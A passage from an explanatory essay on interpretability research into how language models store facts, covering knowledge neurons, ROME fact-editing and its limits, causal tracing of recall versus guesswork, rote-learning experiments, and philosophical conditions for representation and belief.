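But it lowered the probability of "scattered" too. Grammar doesn't require a plural noun after "scattered", as "scattered rioting" shows, but the word occurs more often with plurals. So the neuron seems to track which words tend to go together, and the grammatical category describes that pattern only approximately. Niu and colleagues infer that knowledge neurons for facts may be similar, since the same search finds both and they look alike.

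The comparison shows that finding a few influential neurons doesn't specifically indicate factual knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about what the whole model knows. BERT chose the grammatical form in 100% of these sentences before the ablation and 94.8% after it. A neuron that follows a rough statistical pattern can contribute to a system that gets the grammar right, and Niu and colleagues agree that the rest of the model determines the final output.

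They also tried causal tracing on grammar. Meng, Bau and colleagues had used it on facts and found two separate stages, with feed-forward layers important at the subject and attention at the end of the prompt. The two stages weren't distinguishable for grammar or for many individual facts.

### Edits that don't follow through

Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME changes a fact or only a way of expressing it. Someone who comes to believe that Canada's capital is Rome, not Ottawa, should answer accordingly whether asked about the country or either city. After such an edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But when a sentence began with "Ottawa", the model still called it the capital of Canada, and when one began with "Rome", it still called it the capital of Italy.

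A second edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". On larger sets of facts, ROME made the direct change over 96% of the time in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, but did much worse with reversed statements and synonyms.

The failure with reversed statements is weaker evidence than it may seem. ROME changes a layer's output at the name "Canada", and the model completes a sentence that begins with "Ottawa" without first processing that name. Meng, Bau and colleagues had already said that changing the reversed statement takes a second edit. The model may have learned the two directions separately, in which case changing one leaves a correct memory of the other in place.

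The failure with synonyms is more informative. If the slots responded to the idea of a toothache, "tooth pain" should produce similar coefficients and so retrieve the edited output. The failure suggests that the edit was tied to particular words. This may not be true of what the model originally learned about dentists, since ROME computed k from one expression and could not include coefficients that only the other expression produces.

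In a third example, the researchers changed the verb after "The authors" from "are" to "is". The change didn't spread to "The pilots", and they took this as a sign that ROME alters particular word associations rather than a rule. But ROME is designed to change one subject at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues counted it as a success when Millikan stayed a physical scientist after the edit to Curie. An example can be evidence against ROME only if the fact or rule requires the change to spread.

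A fairer test is whether the model also gets the logical consequences of an edit right. In the evaluation by Yao and colleagues, an edit might change the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard, and the model should then say that he studied in Boston instead of Dublin. Edits survived rewording about 90% of the time but produced the right consequences only about 50% of the time. Facts that Li wrote into a phrase table also mostly failed this kind of test, unless the question's wording led straight to the second fact.

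### A right answer without recall

An unedited model can also produce a fact without knowing it. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" might have learned where she was born, or it might be inferring the country from her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova and colleagues point out that earlier studies treated all correct answers as recall. They found that, of 1,209 facts in a standard set for tracing GPT-2 XL, 510 probably allowed this kind of shortcut and 365 were probably too obscure for the model to have memorised.

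They built separate test sets for four situations with a method called PRISM (no relation to the PRISM method for describing neurons):

- **Generic text:** the model continues an ordinary Wikipedia sentence, and the next word isn't a fact.
- **Guesswork:** the model names something of the right type, such as a city, but changes its answer when the wording changes.
- **Heuristics:** the model answers consistently about an invented person, so it must be relying on the form of the name or on the wording of the prompt.
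- **Exact recall:** the model gives the correct answer consistently about a well-known subject, and the researchers' filters find no shortcut.

An answer counted as consistent only if it was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. Saynova and colleagues then ran causal tracing on 1,000 examples of each kind.

| Situation | Where restoring feed-forward outputs helped most in GPT-2 XL |
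|---|---|
| Generic text | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt |
| Guesswork | Late layers, at the last token of the prompt |
| Heuristics | No position stood out |
| Exact recall | Middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name |

Only exact recall produced the pattern that Meng, Bau and colleagues had taken as a sign of memory. In an equal mix of recall, heuristics and guesswork, the average still showed this pattern, although two thirds of the examples didn't. An average over correct answers can therefore look like recall even if the model produced most of them another way.

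The result strengthens the case that middle feed-forward layers are involved in memory, because they matter when the model recalls a fact but not when it continues ordinary text. It also shows that a correct answer isn't enough to establish knowledge. Most philosophers hold that a correct guess made by luck isn't knowledge, and here the model produces guesses through different internal processing than recalled facts. A small classifier could identify the situation from the tracing results alone 72% to 78% of the time in three models, where chance would give 25%.

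The subjects' fame may explain part of the difference, though. The recall examples involve well-known subjects, while the heuristics examples involve invented people. A model probably processes any familiar name more richly than an unfamiliar one, whether or not it uses the fact in question. Comparing recall and guesswork for equally famous people would separate the effect of fame from that of recall. The recall set for GPT-2 XL also contains only 191 different facts in various wordings. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters let some doubtful cases through and that their results depend on how high the answer's probability is.

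### What a model can do with a memorised fact

The failed edits suggest that a stored association may be tied to the wording that created it. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, tested whether this tie is permanent. They had GPT-4 invent 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as mother and child, and then trained language models in two phases.

In the first phase, the model memorised each pair with a meaningless marker between the two names. In the second, the researchers trained the model again on some of the pairs, using an ordinary question such as who someone's mother is. They tested it on pairs that had appeared only with the marker, and on new wordings.

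After 20 passes through the pairs, Qwen2.5-1.5B could complete them almost perfectly with the marker but answered only 36% of ordinary questions. One pass through 50 pairs with a single wording raised this to 76%. In the set of facts about authors, eight passes through a single pair with a single wording were enough to reach 76%. More thorough memorisation also improved accuracy on new wordings, which, with 50 pairs in the second phase, was 35% after three passes in the first phase and 98% after 20.

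The second phase couldn't have taught the model the pairs it left out. Those pairs must already have been in the weights, in a form that ordinary questions couldn't retrieve. Failure on a reworded question is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact, or that it has stored only a string of words. Inside the models, the marker's vector also became more similar to the vectors for new wordings of the relation (cosine similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.71), but not to those for unrelated questions.

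The effect carried over to questions in German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, even though all the second-phase training was in English. The accuracy scoring was somewhat lenient, because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens. The average probability of the right name for new English wordings rose from 0 to only 0.17.

Reversed questions and questions with two steps were much harder.

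| Test | Without the two-phase method | With it | With the facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed question | 1% | 26% | 100% |
| Question that combines two facts | 14% | 36% | 95% |

For the reversed questions, the second phase included reversed versions of some pairs, so the model had to see examples of reversal before it could apply it to other pairs. In the two-step test, the model memorised who was whose mother, then learned where the children studied, and had to combine the two. Accuracy stayed at 14% after 5, 10 and 15 passes of memorisation and rose only after 20. The claim that memorisation helps with this kind of reasoning therefore depends on a single result.

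The last column shows that the same kind of model reversed and combined facts almost perfectly when they were in the prompt. It had trouble when the facts existed only in its weights, so the difficulty isn't with reasoning as such. Wu and colleagues ran the reversal test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well today's largest models would do.

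A further experiment makes it hard to say exactly what such a model has stored. After the model had memorised 100 pairs of people as mother and child, the researchers fine-tuned it on statements that, in 50 of the pairs, the first person was abusing the second. The model then made the same claim about the other 50 pairs, while still answering questions about mothers correctly. The weights apparently hold, among other things, a link between two names, and what that link means depends on how the rest of the model has learned to use it.

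### Conditions for representation and belief

Philosophers have tried to say in general when an internal state represents something. Jacqueline Harding, who proposed a way to make the idea testable for language models, gives three conditions: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, who ask what would count as a belief in a language model, also require coherence. Applied to slots, the four conditions come to roughly this:

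- **Information:** the state of the slots varies with some property, so that one can tell from the slots whether the property is present.
- **Use:** the model relies on that information to produce its output.
- **Misrepresentation:** the slots can be wrong. They can be in the state that normally goes with the property when the property is absent, and the model then behaves as if it were present.
- **Coherence:** the things that the model treats as true fit together, across different wordings and along with their consequences.

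A successful probe supports the first condition, and an ablation that harms a specific ability supports the second. The other two conditions get less attention, but they are the ones on which a slot, a group of slots and a whole model differ most.

| Condition | One slot: the baseball neuron | A group: a layer after a ROME edit | The whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, it separates baseball players from other athletes | Yes, its output at "Pierre Curie" carries the new profession | Yes, for the many facts it can produce |
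| Use | Yes, switching it off raises the loss on baseball players | Yes, later text describes him as a physician | Yes |
| Misrepresentation | Unclear | Yes, he was a physicist | Yes, it can give false answers with confidence |
| Coherence | Doesn't apply | Partial | Depends on the fact and the test |

The baseball neuron that the Google DeepMind researchers studied also responds to "External" in the heading "External Links". The neuron might indicate baseball, in which case this response is an error, or it might indicate "baseball or the word External", in which case both responses are correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If we can always add the mistakes to the definition of what the neuron indicates, nothing counts as a mistake and the condition is empty.

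To apply the use condition, researchers could check how the neuron's response to "External" affects the output. If the response makes baseball words more likely, and later layers process the text as if it were about sport, there is a good case for calling the response an error. If later layers cancel the response or use it for something else, the neuron has a different role in that text.

Even if the neuron passes this test, it represents "baseball", which isn't a fact. A fact is a claim about something, such as that a certain person plays baseball. One slot could in principle hold such a fact if its key matched only one person and its value promoted that person's sport. But the slots with known roles mostly do less. The "John" neuron and the others that Shone and Dunlap traced generally contribute something related to a fact, not the fact itself.

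The case that slots represent facts is stronger for groups than for single slots. After the edit to Pierre Curie, the layer's output at his name is wrong about him, and the error spreads to sentences that the researchers never specified. The model even makes up a vaccine to fit his new career. This is strong evidence that the layer's output represents something about Curie, because later parts of the model use it as information about him. However, researchers created that state. For slots that ordinary training produced, the closest equivalent is the Texas group in the circuit that Arora and colleagues traced. That group supplied the state that the rest of the calculation used.

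Neither group comes close to having a belief by itself. Coherence is a relation between many commitments, and a single layer can't check whether its outputs about Ottawa and Canada are consistent. We can therefore test for coherence only in the behaviour of the whole model.

Results for the whole model are mixed so far. After very little further training, a model can recall memorised facts when prompted in new wordings and other languages. Small models, at least, are much worse at recalling these facts in reverse or combining them. A model may therefore satisfy the conditions for some facts but not others, or for a fact in only one direction. Even a correct and consistent answer may be based on how a name looks, according to Saynova and colleagues.

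Knowing a fact is thus something a whole model does, to a greater or lesser degree, and "by virtue of those slots" can only mean that the slots are part of the explanation. This is still useful to establish, because when a model outputs that Lindgren was born in Sweden, we can't determine from the answer alone whether it recalled the fact or guessed from her name. Examining its middle feed-forward layers can help.
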